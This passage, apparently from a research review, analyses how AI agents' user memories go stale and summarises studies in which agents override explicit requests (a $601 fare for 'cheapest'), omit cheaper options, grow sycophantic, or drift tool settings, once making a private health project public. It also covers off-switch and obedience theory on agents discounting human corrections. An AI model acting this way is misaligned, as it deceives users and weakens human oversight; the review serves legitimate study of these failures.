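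An estimator that starts with no opinion and counts every lunch equally still gives a 61/67, or 91%, chance that she wants meat. The simplest remedy is to let old evidence fade. Suppose each past choice loses 10% of its weight every time she makes a new one. If *a* is the number of choices she has made since a given lunch, the estimate becomes

$$P(\text{meat}) = \frac{1 + \sum_{\text{meat lunches}} 0.9^{a}}{2 + \sum_{\text{all lunches}} 0.9^{a}}$$

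After her five swaps, the sixty meat lunches have a combined weight of 5.9 and the five vegetarian ones 4.1, so the chance of meat is 6.9/12.0, or 57.5%. Two more vegetarian lunches bring that chance below one half. If every lunch counted equally, it would take 61 vegetarian lunches, or more than twelve weeks of weekdays.

Fading limits how sure the agent can be, even while Dana's tastes stay the same. The weights of her past choices can never add up to more than 10, so the estimate can never exceed 11/12, or about 92%, even if she eats meat every day for ten years. If her agent orders without asking only when the estimate is at least 95%, it will ask her every day for as long as she uses it.

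A better method allows for sudden change. Suppose that before each lunch there is a 1-in-500 chance that Dana's habits have just changed, which is about once every two years of weekdays, and that nothing is known about her new habits. She then picks three vegetarian dishes in a row. If her habits are the same as before, the chance of those three picks is 1/62 × 2/63 × 3/64, or about 1 in 42,000. If her habits changed just before the first pick, the chance is 1 in 4. Multiplying this by the 1-in-500 chance of a change gives 1 in 2,000. A change is therefore about 21 times as likely as no change, and the forecast switches to vegetarian.

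| Method | Chance of meat after 60 meat lunches | After 5 vegetarian lunches | Vegetarian lunches needed to go below one half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal count | 98% | 91% | 61 |
| Fading count | 92% | 57.5% | 7 |
| Count that allows for a sudden change | 98% | About 17% | 3 |

The last method stays confident while Dana's choices are stable and adapts fastest when they change. But it needs an estimate of how often people change, which is one reason data like Li and colleagues' would be useful. It would also adjust its forecasts if Dana's lunch choices changed only because a vegetarian friend joined her from Monday to Wednesday. All three methods only forecast what she will choose, so they don't settle whether a later preference should always prevail over an earlier one.

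An agent that runs on a language model may not do arithmetic like this. In most of the benchmark's histories, the simulated user expressed the new preference more often than the old one. Yet in two of the three question sets, models did worse on those histories than on ones where the old preference came up more often.

Designers can add the arithmetic in a separate program. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents*, track five features of conversational style, such as tone, length and formality, and keep two averages of each. One is a plain average over the most recent turns. The other is an exponential moving average, which updates as

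$$\text{EMA}_t = \beta \cdot \text{EMA}_{t-1} + (1-\beta) \cdot p_t$$

where *p* is the latest value and β sets how slowly the past fades. The system blends the two averages to decide how the agent should write. It also treats a wide gap between them, relative to their usual variation, as a sign that the user has changed.

Suppose Dana's lunches are scored 1 for meat and 0 for vegetarian, the recent average covers her last five lunches, and β is 0.9. After her first vegetarian lunch, the recent average is 0.8 and the moving average is 0.9. After her fifth, the recent average is 0 and the moving average is 0.59. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.59, which should be enough to trigger an update, or at least a question.

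The evidence for the system is thin. Sun and colleagues showed that it improved small language models' scores on questions about long dialogues, but those questions test recall of the conversation, not whether the agent has kept up with a change in the user. They tested a change in preference with a single five-message dialogue, where a user first wants short jokes and then asks for a thorough explanation of quantum computing. Human raters gave the replies 4.5 out of 5 for fit to the user with the system and 2.2 without it. But the user had openly asked for more detail, so the system had little to infer. It also measures the user's preferred length from the agent's own recent replies, so it can mistake the agent's habits for the user's preferences.

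### What fast forgetting loses

Once a year, Dana takes her father out for a birthday lunch and always picks somewhere without music. By the next birthday she has had about 250 other lunches. If each one reduces the weight her agent gives to every earlier choice by 10%, last year's choice has about four trillionths of its original weight. Her preference is as strong as before, but it hasn't come up since.

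Forgetting more slowly would preserve more of the birthday lunch's weight, but the agent would again adapt too slowly to the user's change in diet. For that choice to keep half its weight after a year, the agent would have to forget only about 0.28% per lunch. At that rate, it would take 52 vegetarian lunches for the weekday forecast to drop below one half, almost as many as with no forgetting.

The agent could instead count birthdays separately, so that only another birthday reduces the weight of the last one. But then it learns very slowly. After three quiet birthdays, Dana would have to choose somewhere with music three years running before the forecast changed. Tuning can't fix this because a yearly choice provides only one piece of evidence a year, so the agent does better to ask about rare choices.

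Many proposed memory systems use some form of fading. *Novel Memory Forgetting Techniques for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) measures a memory's age from when the agent stored it, whereas the rule from Lam and colleagues measures it from the last use. *FadeMem* (2026) sets the rate of fading by how relevant a memory is and how often the agent uses it, and reduced storage by 45% in its tests. That may be a sensible way to save space, but it would do little to help with Dana's birthday lunch.

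*Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) gives different kinds of information different lifespans. Stable facts last, routines grow stronger with repetition, and passing events soon disappear. This avoids the drawbacks of a single rate of forgetting, provided the system can classify information correctly. For example, Dana's five vegetarian lunches could be the start of a routine or a passing event, and on the fifth day only Dana knows which it is.

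### Old notes that stay in use

Forgetting too slowly has a cost that researchers have measured more directly. Jiang and colleagues tested what happens when a short-term interest, such as shipping a car or planning a cruise, has run its course. An AI judge recorded how often the agents' answers still relied on it:

| How the agent used the past | Answers that relied on the expired interest |
| --- | --- |
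| GPT-5.5 with a profile that it kept rewriting | 25.7% |
| Coding agents that searched the stored records | 37% to 40% |
| GPT-5.5 with Mem0, which stores short facts and retrieves similar ones | 51.4% |

Mem0 dates its facts, so the agent had some information about how old they were. But a search finds facts by topic, so a question about holidays can still bring up a cruise that is over. A model that rewrites a profile can drop the cruise before anyone asks about holidays. Notes helped here but hurt in Li and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because recognising that a plan is over is easier than working out what someone will want after a promotion. The researchers' own pipeline set when each interest expired, so these rates measure how agents handle simulated expiry, not how often they annoy real people.

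Dates can show when some memories need updating. OpenAI gives the example of a memory that a user is going to Singapore in July. ChatGPT's background process should rewrite that memory once the trip is over, so that ChatGPT stops recommending restaurants there. According to The Decoder, ChatGPT's score on OpenAI's own test of whether memories are up to date rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. Dates don't help with Dana's taste for meat, however, because it never had an end date.

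Memory can be worse than no memory when old entries stay active. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared an append-only memory, which adds entries and never removes any, with no memory. In the main test, a simple program had to choose the right tool for a series of tasks, and the rule for which tool worked reversed partway through. The test did not involve user preferences or a language model. During the reversal, the program succeeded 21% of the time with append-only memory and 31% with no memory. The results were almost the same when the program worked with real data files.

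A memory that replaced each entry with the latest success also scored 21%, because while the program kept choosing the old tool, it had no success to record. A personal agent could get stuck in the same way if it learned only from the orders its user accepted.

The researchers separately simulated changing preferences, with new feedback that contradicted a stored profile. After the reversal, append-only memory scored 14%, while no memory scored 84%. That gap is far larger than the one in the tool test, probably because the recent feedback was enough to answer most questions and the old profile could only mislead.

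In Zhou and colleagues' remedy, the agent files each memory under a label, such as "Dana's weekday lunch", and counts how often later evidence confirms or contradicts it. The agent then estimates whether the entry still holds, using the same rule of succession that gives Dana's 91%, and retires the entry if the estimate falls below 0.3. After sixty meat lunches, it would take 142 vegetarian ones to retire the entry this way. A second check uses only recent outcomes and retires the entry when fewer than about a third of them agree with it, which could happen within days. Retired entries are archived and can become active again if later evidence supports them again.

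In the tool test, removing outdated entries raised success during the reversal to 95%. In the preference simulation, it scored 87% after the reversal. This repaired the damage that memory had done, but results over the whole run were statistically indistinguishable from having no memory. The method also relies on old and new evidence having the same label. It can match a vegetarian lunch to a meat lunch, but it can't link a remark about a promotion to the entry on how someone likes to receive advice. Corrupting 20% of the labels in the tool test lowered success during the reversal from 95% to 78%.

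Other designs store a preference's history along with its current value. *TransMem* (2026) stores each change as a link between the old state and the new one, so an agent that finds "Dana eats meat" also finds what replaced it. In tests with two Qwen models, *TransMem* had the best overall scores on two personal memory benchmarks. *HabitusMem* (2026) stores preferences as beliefs that later evidence can revise, and records the situations in which each one applies.

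An agent can notice a change in its user's preferences and then apply it too widely. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) used four simulated users to test whether agents learn how their users like to be helped. Agents with retrieval-based memory were no better at choosing the right preference than agents with no memory. An agent that kept its notes in files did better and picked up changes faster, but it also applied preferences in situations they were not meant for.

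## When the agent follows the profile instead of the instruction

An agent can follow its profile of a user over the user's explicit request, even when the profile is accurate and current. Testing for this requires a clear request and a profile that suggests a different choice. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this by having rich and poor simulated users ask for the cheapest flight.

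### Identical requests from rich and poor users

The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex, who differed in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each attribute had a favourable and an unfavourable version, and the 32 users covered every combination. The 16 wealthy users therefore had the same mix of jobs, health and neighbourhoods as the 16 poor ones.

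The agent chose from a fixed catalogue of 200 options in each of three domains: flights from Denver to Chicago ($91 to $883), health insurance plans ($85 to $1,350 a month) and doctoral programmes in computer science. It returned five recommendations, and the researchers recorded their average price. Users made four kinds of request. For flights, they asked for any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, or one under $200.

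The study tested 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families under 14 conditions that varied what the agent could learn about the user. In one condition it learned nothing, and in another the prompt contained the whole profile. In the rest, the agent could either look up the five attributes with a tool, sometimes with one attribute blocked, or open some or all of ten emails. The study ran about 325,000 experiments, each a single request with no earlier interaction between the agent and the user.

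Eight of the 13 models recommended significantly more expensive options to the wealthy users in every domain that produced usable data. When agents could look up the full profile, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest price gaps overall, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance, compared with $92 and $122 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials but had a flight gap of only $13, so a model can look up this information without it changing the recommendation much.

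Those figures average all four kinds of request, which need separate treatment. "Find me a flight" says nothing about price, so the agent has to choose a price level itself. On neutral requests like this, the profile moved recommendations for wealthy users up by 35.9 percentile points in the catalogue's price ranking. It moved those for poor users down by 2.4 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. A rich traveller may well want the nonstop flight, and a friend booking for them might pick it too, so the increase may not be upselling, even though it looks like it. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured prices and not whether users would be better off. They also raise a privacy objection, since a person's email about their retirement savings was never meant to help choose a flight.

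They call the whole pattern "adversarial delegation", although they assume nothing about the agents' intentions. The term covers both neutral and explicit requests, but only explicit requests clearly show an agent putting the profile ahead of an instruction.

### Asking for the cheapest flight

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poor ones. About 50 of the 200 flights in the catalogue cost less than $200, so it could have shown the wealthy users much cheaper options. In one example from the paper, an agent read three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket to a user who wanted the most affordable fare, even though an economy ticket was available for $91.

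The $208 is the difference between the two groups, although the paper's discussion describes it as the amount by which users overshot the cheapest option. The wealthy users' average was $245 above the lowest fare. Some of that was unavoidable, because an agent that has to list five flights can hardly average the lowest fare of $91.

Priyanshu and colleagues report separate results for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, which both largely complied. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Opus 4.8, about the same as if one of the five flights had cost $100 more. Opus 4.8 steered more than any other model overall, yet it mostly followed the instruction when it was explicit. A model's behaviour on open requests is therefore a poor guide to whether it will override a clear one.

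The paper concludes that agents override users' preferences "in most cases", which is a stronger claim than these results support. The evidence of a large override comes from one model, and all 13 models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026. The agents also only made recommendations, so a user could have checked the prices before paying. But the agents rarely mentioned any tradeoff, and usually offered the more expensive itinerary without saying that a cheaper one existed. If an agent booked without asking, the user might never learn about the cheaper option.

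A price limit worked better than the word "cheapest". Asking for a flight under $200 brought the gap close to zero for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap shrank partly because the average prices of two lists of flights can't differ by more than $109 when every flight costs between $91 and $200. A number is also harder to reinterpret than "cheapest", which the researchers suspect an agent with a user profile interprets relative to its estimate of what the user can comfortably afford.

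*When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026) offers some support for this idea. In its experiment, an agent shopped for headphones with either a description of the buyer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, or a secret dollar budget. Another model then read the agent's conversation with the seller and estimated the most the buyer would pay. For every $100 the researchers added to the buyer's intended limit, the estimate rose by about $100 when the agent had a description and by $21 when it had a budget. They attribute this to role coherence, which means that a model representing a character asks questions and weighs prices as that character would.

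Role coherence could explain why a profile changes how an agent interprets "cheapest." But the agent also had orders to keep the budget secret, which may account for part of the difference. The experiment also measured what the conversations revealed about the buyer, not what the agent would have bought.

### Hiding information from the agent

If the profile causes the steering, an obvious remedy is to show the agent less of it. The flight gaps for three of the models show how unevenly this works:

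| What the agent could see | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five attributes | $107 | $198 | $177 |
| Everything except finances | −$11 | $4 | $17 |
| Everything except employment | $117 | $224 | $197 |
| Email subject lines only | $1 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Two emails | $68 | $248 | $175 |
| All ten emails | $23 | $59 | $91 |

Hiding the user's finances nearly eliminated the flight gap for all 13 models, but the study's design all but guaranteed this result. A wealthy Alex was just as likely as a poor one to have an hourly job or live in a cheap neighbourhood, so the rest of the profile couldn't distinguish the two groups. Among real people, jobs and neighbourhoods go along with wealth, so an agent that couldn't see someone's bank balance could still often guess it from their job title.

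Hiding employment had the opposite effect, widening the flight gap for 12 of the 13 models and GPT-5.5's insurance gap by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month. The researchers suggest that agents relied more heavily on the financial information that remained. The balanced design may again be part of the reason. Half of the wealthy users had low-paid jobs, which would have made them look less rich, and hiding the job removed that evidence. For a real executive, hiding the job might narrow the gap a little.

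In the email tests, more context did not always mean more steering. Each inbox had two emails about each attribute, with the same subject lines for rich and poor users, and no model showed a significant gap when it could see only those lines. Gemini 2.5 Flash's gap was $175 when it could open two emails and $91 when it could open all ten. In 97% of the two-email trials, it opened both financial emails, so it read only about the user's money. With the full inbox, it also read about the user's health, job and home, which probably diluted the effect. The largest Qwen model's gap hardly changed, at $80 with two emails and $87 with ten.

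Limiting how much an agent reads can therefore backfire if the agent chooses what to read. But these figures are averages across all four kinds of request, so they don't show whether knowing more about the user makes an agent more likely to obey when the user asks for the cheapest flight.

### Personal traits in unrelated settings

When an agent runs software, it fills in settings that the user may never look at, such as how thoroughly to check a file or who can see it. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories of a user's private life affect the settings an agent chooses for work tasks.

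The study's 105 scenarios cover seven professional fields and five traits: impatience, thrift, a preference for simplicity, comfort with risk, and self-reliance. In one scenario, the agent has to merge a large product catalogue, and its memory includes a note that the user skims novels. This habit is irrelevant to the task, but it could lead the agent to run a "quick" check of the data when it should run a "comprehensive" one.

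Any extra text in a prompt can alter what a model does, so the researchers also tested neutral memories of similar length and detail. They ran each task five times with no memories, five times with neutral ones and five times with memories that showed the trait. If *P* is the set of settings that matter for the task, and *D* the set of those that changed from their no-memory value to a worse one, the degradation rate *r* and the excess degradation Δ are

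$$r = \frac{|D|}{|P|}, \qquad \Delta = r_{\text{trait}} - r_{\text{neutral}}$$

Suppose a tool has four important settings. If memories showing impatience worsen two of them on average, the rate is 0.50. If neutral memories worsen an average of 0.2 settings, the rate is 0.05, so the excess is 0.45. Across the eight models in the study, the rate ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories and from 0.38 to 0.83 with memories showing a trait such as impatience.

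Those results are worst cases, because a language model revised each scenario over four attempts to make the drift as large as possible. Dabas and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often drift happens in ordinary use. Some memories also shared words with the settings, such as "quick". When the researchers replaced those memories with ones written for a different scenario, 85% of the excess degradation remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

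*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) attributes much over-personalisation to models' tendency to reuse and extend whatever is already in the prompt, which is consistent with the importance of shared words. In its example, a user who likes a house full of guests wants to buy something for a moody cat. Adding the note about guests to the prompt makes the model much more likely to use words it would otherwise almost never have used.

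Real software has settings open to the same problem. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% of them as vulnerable. In tests on copies of the tools, they induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 unflagged ones. In one case, the agent changed a code project subject to health-privacy law from private to public.

Most of this is not substitution, because the user never said which setting to use, but it suggests how substitution could arise. In Llama 3.3, an open model whose internal activity the researchers could inspect, trait memories shifted that activity in the same direction as direct orders to be hasty or frugal. Shifting it back restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases. If a model processes "Dana is impatient" in much the same way as "be quick", a real instruction to take care has to compete with the memory as if it were another instruction.

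The memory system can make this worse by dropping the context of a remark, as when Dana's request about one week's lunches becomes a general rule. It can also make the agent's own idea look like an instruction from the user. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that offers to decline all future sales pitches. One user accepts, while another changes the subject. When the next pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it for the first user and ask the second.

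The researchers tested four smaller models with six ways of handling memory, and no combination got both halves of such a pair right more than 23% of the time. Giving the agent the text of its old proposals often made the results worse. With one Qwen model and the memory product Mem0, the share of ignored proposals that the agent carried out rose from 26% to 53%. In a separate test, that model's score on the pairs rose from 9% to 34% when the researchers labelled each proposal as accepted or not.

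### Stored beliefs and a filter for them

A profile also contains the user's opinions, which can affect answers that ought to depend on the facts. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 questions where a stored belief might lead the agent to agree with the user, using three memory products and OpenClaw, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Sycophancy failures rose from 19.3% without memory to between 37.5% and 44.9% with it, according to the paper's summary. The results for individual models average slightly higher, at about 40% to 45%.

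The effect varied widely between models. Memory raised the failure rate of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 30.5% to as much as 90%, and that of GPT-5.1 from 2.5% to at most 8.5%. Without Qwen3-8B, the average failure rate still roughly doubled, from 17% to between 32% and 36%.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect on factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave sycophantic answers 19% of the time without memory and 32% to 43% of the time with it, depending on which of seven memory systems it used. The paper also traced a smaller model's errors with three of the systems. Just over 60% of these errors came after the system had found the relevant memory, so better search alone would not have prevented them.

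Zhang and colleagues propose a filter called MemGate, which sits between the memory search and the prompt. An ordinary search picks the memories whose embeddings are most similar to the request's. MemGate is a small neural network that looks at the request and a memory together and turns down some of the numbers in the memory's embedding before the comparison:

$$S = \frac{q \cdot (v \odot g)}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert v \odot g \rVert}$$

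Here *q* is the request's embedding, *v* is the memory's embedding, and *g* is a list of weights between 0 and 1, each of which multiplies the corresponding number in *v*. The researchers trained the network on 1,640 artificial examples, each pairing a request with one memory that should influence the answer and one that should not. For example, a memory about Dana's medical history might share many words with a work email she wants to send, but get a low score once the filter reduces the misleading numbers in *v*.

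For GPT-4o-mini on OpenClaw, the filter worked very well against one kind of failure and much less well against the others:

| Failure | No memory | Memory | Memory with MemGate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using information from an unrelated area of life | – | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Sycophancy | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| Tool drift | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |

MemGate removed about three-fifths of the tool drift that memory had added, but only about a quarter of the added sycophancy. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it cut tool drift from 77–91% to 26–29%, close to the 23% without memory. The paper's introduction gives tool drift without memory as 5.1%, but the results for individual models without memory average about 39%, so memory adds less tool drift than the introduction implies.

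Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining sycophancy partly to the model's tendency to agree. The filter's approach may also contribute. It scores each memory against the topic of the request, and a user's belief about vaccines is relevant to a question about vaccines. The agent may need that belief to explain the subject well, but it shouldn't treat the belief as evidence. A filter that only admits or excludes a memory can't control how the agent uses it.

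The same difficulty would probably arise when a user asks for the cheapest flight. The note "Usually flies business class" is highly relevant to a flight request, so a relevance filter would likely let it through. The agent needs a rule that the note can't override the word "cheapest". Zhang and colleagues did not test that kind of conflict.

Telling the agent to be careful also has drawbacks. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, telling it to use memory only when appropriate helped when a memory conflicted with the evidence, but lowered scores by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the user would have wanted a personalized answer. Asking the agent "Are you sure?" generally made results worse. In Dabas and colleagues' tests with tool settings, a warning in the prompt cut GPT-5.4's degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the 0.07 with neutral memories.

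### The case for using the profile

An agent that ignored everything its user left unsaid would be nearly useless. Someone with a peanut allergy should not have to mention it every time they order dinner. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested 16 systems on preferences that simulated users had revealed earlier. The profile had too little influence in these tests. Even the best systems acted on no more than about two-thirds of the preferences they could recall. In the paper's example, an agent has stored a user's peanut allergy but recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. Systems did worst on preferences related to health and therapy, where a mistake could matter most.

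People don't always like the results when the profile has more influence, though. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on their own memories and the other did not:

| How the model was told to use memories | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
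| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only when they would clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The participants were real people judging the use of their own information, which is rare in this field. However, the researchers chose pairs in which memory had made a large difference, so the results don't describe ordinary conversations, and the participants judged answers, not actions. Preferences also depended on the model. With the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48% to 37%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory by 60% to 31%. Automatic judges chose the answers with memory much more often than the participants did. Many tests of personalisation rely on such judges, so agents may score higher on those tests by using the profile more than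 people want.

Together, these findings give a reasonable defence of the agents that answered "find me a flight" differently for rich and poor users. The request left the choice open, people often want an agent to fill such gaps, and nobody measured whether the users would have been happier with cheaper flights.

The defence is much weaker when the user asks for the cheapest flight. An agent can use an unstated preference to decide what an instruction leaves open, such as which of two $91 flights to take, but here the user has already decided how to weigh price against comfort. A wealthy person may have reasons for saving money that don't appear in their emails, or may just want to. Their tax return isn't good evidence that they didn't mean what they said about a flight. Formal arguments for letting a machine override an order when its own estimate is good enough don't change that, and neither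 does the distinction in guardianship law between wishes a person has stated and wishes others infer.

Rich and poor users made the same request from the same catalogue, so a loose reading of "cheapest" can explain the $208 gap between their prices only if the agent also assumed that the word means something different when a rich person uses it. People do use the word loosely. Few would want to save $4 by adding two stops and a night in an airport, or want a flight that lands after their meeting, however cheap it is. But a loose reading applied to everyone would have raised both groups' prices.

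A mistake from following the instruction is also easier for the user to correct than one from following the profile. Suppose a wealthy Alex asks for the cheapest flight but would be happier in business class. If the agent finds the $91 ticket, Alex can see what it is and ask for something better. But if Alex did want the cheapest flight and the agent recommends the $601 ticket without mentioning the other, Alex may never know there was a choice. The agent can still use what it knows about Alex by putting the $91 flight first and adding that a more comfortable one is available for more money.

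## Why an agent that learns more about its user defers less

Even an agent that reasoned perfectly and aimed only to give its user what the user values would ask fewer questions and follow fewer instructions as it learned more about the user. So when an agent recommends a $601 ticket to someone who asked for the cheapest fare, careless design is the obvious explanation but not the only possible one. The reasons come from mathematical work on whether a capable machine would let people switch it off.

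### When a question is worth its cost

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to the human it serves. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait so the human can stop it. Similarly, an agent about to order lunch can place the order, do nothing, or ask first.

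Let *U* be the value to Dana of ordering meat without asking, +10 if she wants it and −10 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 0. A question costs 0.5 because it interrupts her, and she approves the order only if *U* is positive. If *p* is the agent's confidence that she wants meat, then

$$\text{value of acting} = 10p - 10(1-p), \qquad \text{value of asking} = 10p - 0.5$$

Asking replaces the possible loss of 10 with a certain cost of 0.5. Whether that is a good trade depends on the agent's confidence:

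| Confidence that Dana wants meat | Order without asking | Ask first | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Ask |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | Equal |
| 98% | 9.6 | 9.3 | Order |

Subtracting one formula from the other shows that asking is better by 10(1 − *p*) − 0.5. The first term is the chance that the agent is wrong times the loss a question would prevent, and the second is the loss from asking. Learning more about Dana shrinks the first term but doesn't change the second. If the agent counts every lunch equally, its confidence reaches 95% after 18 meat lunches, so it stops asking in the fourth week.

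That is the right policy as long as the confidence is justified. If Dana has stopped eating meat, the agent loses 10 by ordering, when it would have lost only 0.5 by asking. It gains 0.5 each time it skips the question on a day when she does want meat, so one wrong lunch cancels the gains from 19 right ones.

If Dana swaps the wrong lunches for vegetarian ones, the agent becomes less confident and starts asking again. After 60 meat lunches, three swaps bring its confidence below 95%. After 500, or about two years of weekdays, it takes 26 swaps. The better the agent's record, the longer it keeps ordering the wrong lunch before it asks.

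Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, if asking has no drawback, a robot never loses by asking a human who always decides correctly, and gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. But the gain shrinks towards zero as the robot's uncertainty does. Ignoring any drawback, asking Dana is worth 4 more than acting when the agent is 60% confident and only 0.2 more when it is 98% confident, so even a small drawback eventually outweighs the gain. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, describe a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would do nothing its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless. They conclude that the best agent will sometimes act without asking.

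Designers could make an agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants, so that it keeps asking. In the off-switch paper, the robot served its human best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a personal agent usually does.

### When the user's answer may be wrong

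So far Dana has always answered correctly, but real people misread messages, tap the wrong button and agree to things to be polite. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They show that if the human errs often enough and the robot is confident enough, the robot does better by acting without asking.

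In Dana's case, the condition is simple. Suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever she wants. If questions are free, asking is better than ordering by

$$10\,(1 - p - \varepsilon)$$

so the agent should ask only if her answer is less likely to be wrong than its own guess. With a cost of 0.5, her error rate has to be at least five percentage points lower than the agent's.

Neth (2025) works through a similar case in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. An assistant is 90% sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. Once the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, the assistant does better to book without asking. The threshold is low because a bad booking would harm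 her much less than a good one would benefit her.

Neth also separates asking from deferring. An agent can ask, hear the answer and go ahead anyway. Suppose Dana's agent is 98% sure she wants meat and believes that 5% of her answers are wrong. It asks, and she says no. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the chance that she wants meat is now

$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.05}{0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.95} \approx 72\%$$

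Ordering meat still has an expected value of 4.4, so the agent orders it, which is substitution. The arithmetic is correct, but the 98% it started with is wrong because it came from a time when Dana ate meat. A second refusal would lower the agent's estimate that she wants meat to 12% if her errors were independent, but an agent that attributed both refusals to the same passing mood would lower it much less.

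This undermines much of the appeal of the off-switch game. Nobody knows how to write down everything a person values, and the hope was that designers wouldn't need to, because an uncertain agent would let people correct it. But if the agent can discount what people tell it, its deference depends on the beliefs it started with, and Neth argues that those are presumably just as hard to get right. He adds that an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case can prefer to avoid evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading.

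### Orders as evidence

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns about the human from the human's orders. In each round, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out or do something else.

Every action has a list of features, φ. For a lunch, these might be its price, its spiciness and whether it contains meat. The human's preferences are a list of weights, θ, one for each feature, and the value of an action is the weighted sum θ·φ. The human knows θ and the robot doesn't. The human is "noisily rational", which means that better actions are more likely to be ordered but mistakes happen:

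$$P(\text{order } a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \phi(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

When β is close to 0, the human almost always orders the best action. When β is very large, the orders are nearly random.

Milli and colleagues then define two quantities for each round. Obedience is the probability that the robot does what the human ordered. The autonomy advantage is the average value of what the robot does minus the average value of what the human ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying.

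"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot that correctly updates its beliefs about the human's preferences after every order, and then takes the action with the highest expected value, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. The robot can always choose the ordered action, and it has already counted the order as evidence about those preferences. It therefore disobeys only when it expects another action to be better, and its expectations are correct on average. The two robots do equally well only if the human never errs, in which case the learning robot always obeys too.

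A small version of this model shows why obedience falls. Suppose Dana now places the orders herself, choosing between a meat and a vegetarian lunch. The right lunch is worth 10 to her and the wrong one −10, and she orders the wrong one 10% of the time, which corresponds to β ≈ 9.1. The agent begins with no opinion, so it follows her first order whatever it is. If she orders meat twice and then a vegetarian lunch, the vegetarian order cancels out the evidence from one of the meat orders. That leaves the agent 90% sure that she prefers meat, so it overrides her third order and chooses meat.

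If Dana's preference is fixed, the agent is right to do this. In time it learns her preference almost perfectly and follows only the 90% of her orders that are correct. Each lunch is then worth 10 to her, compared with an average of 8 from an agent that always obeys. The autonomy advantage rises from 0 to 2, and obedience falls from 100% to 90%.

Milli and colleagues prove in general that a robot whose estimate converges on the true θ eventually follows orders only when they are the best available. They saw the same pattern in simulations with ten actions and ten features. Humans who made more mistakes had more to gain from a disobedient robot in the end, but the robot took longer to learn from them because their orders carried less information.

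An agent can reasonably defer less in some situations than in others. A self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who has switched on manual driving by accident.

### Missing features and changed minds

The guarantee holds only if the true θ is among the possibilities the robot considers. A model is misspecified when its assumptions prevent it from representing the truth, however much data it receives. To test the effect of misspecification, Milli and colleagues simulated a robot that tracked fewer or more features than the human cared about.

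When the robot's model was missing features, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose Dana's agent tracks price and spiciness but not whether a dish contains meat. Her vegetarian orders then look like erratic choices about price, and the agent "corrects" them. When the model had extra features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but it still eventually reached the full autonomy advantage. The researchers therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

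They also propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is wrong. During a trial period, which lasted ten orders in the simulations, the robot obeys every order. For each order, it also finds the preferences that best fit that order alone and checks whether they would lead it to choose the action it was told to take. If its model has the right features, they almost always should.

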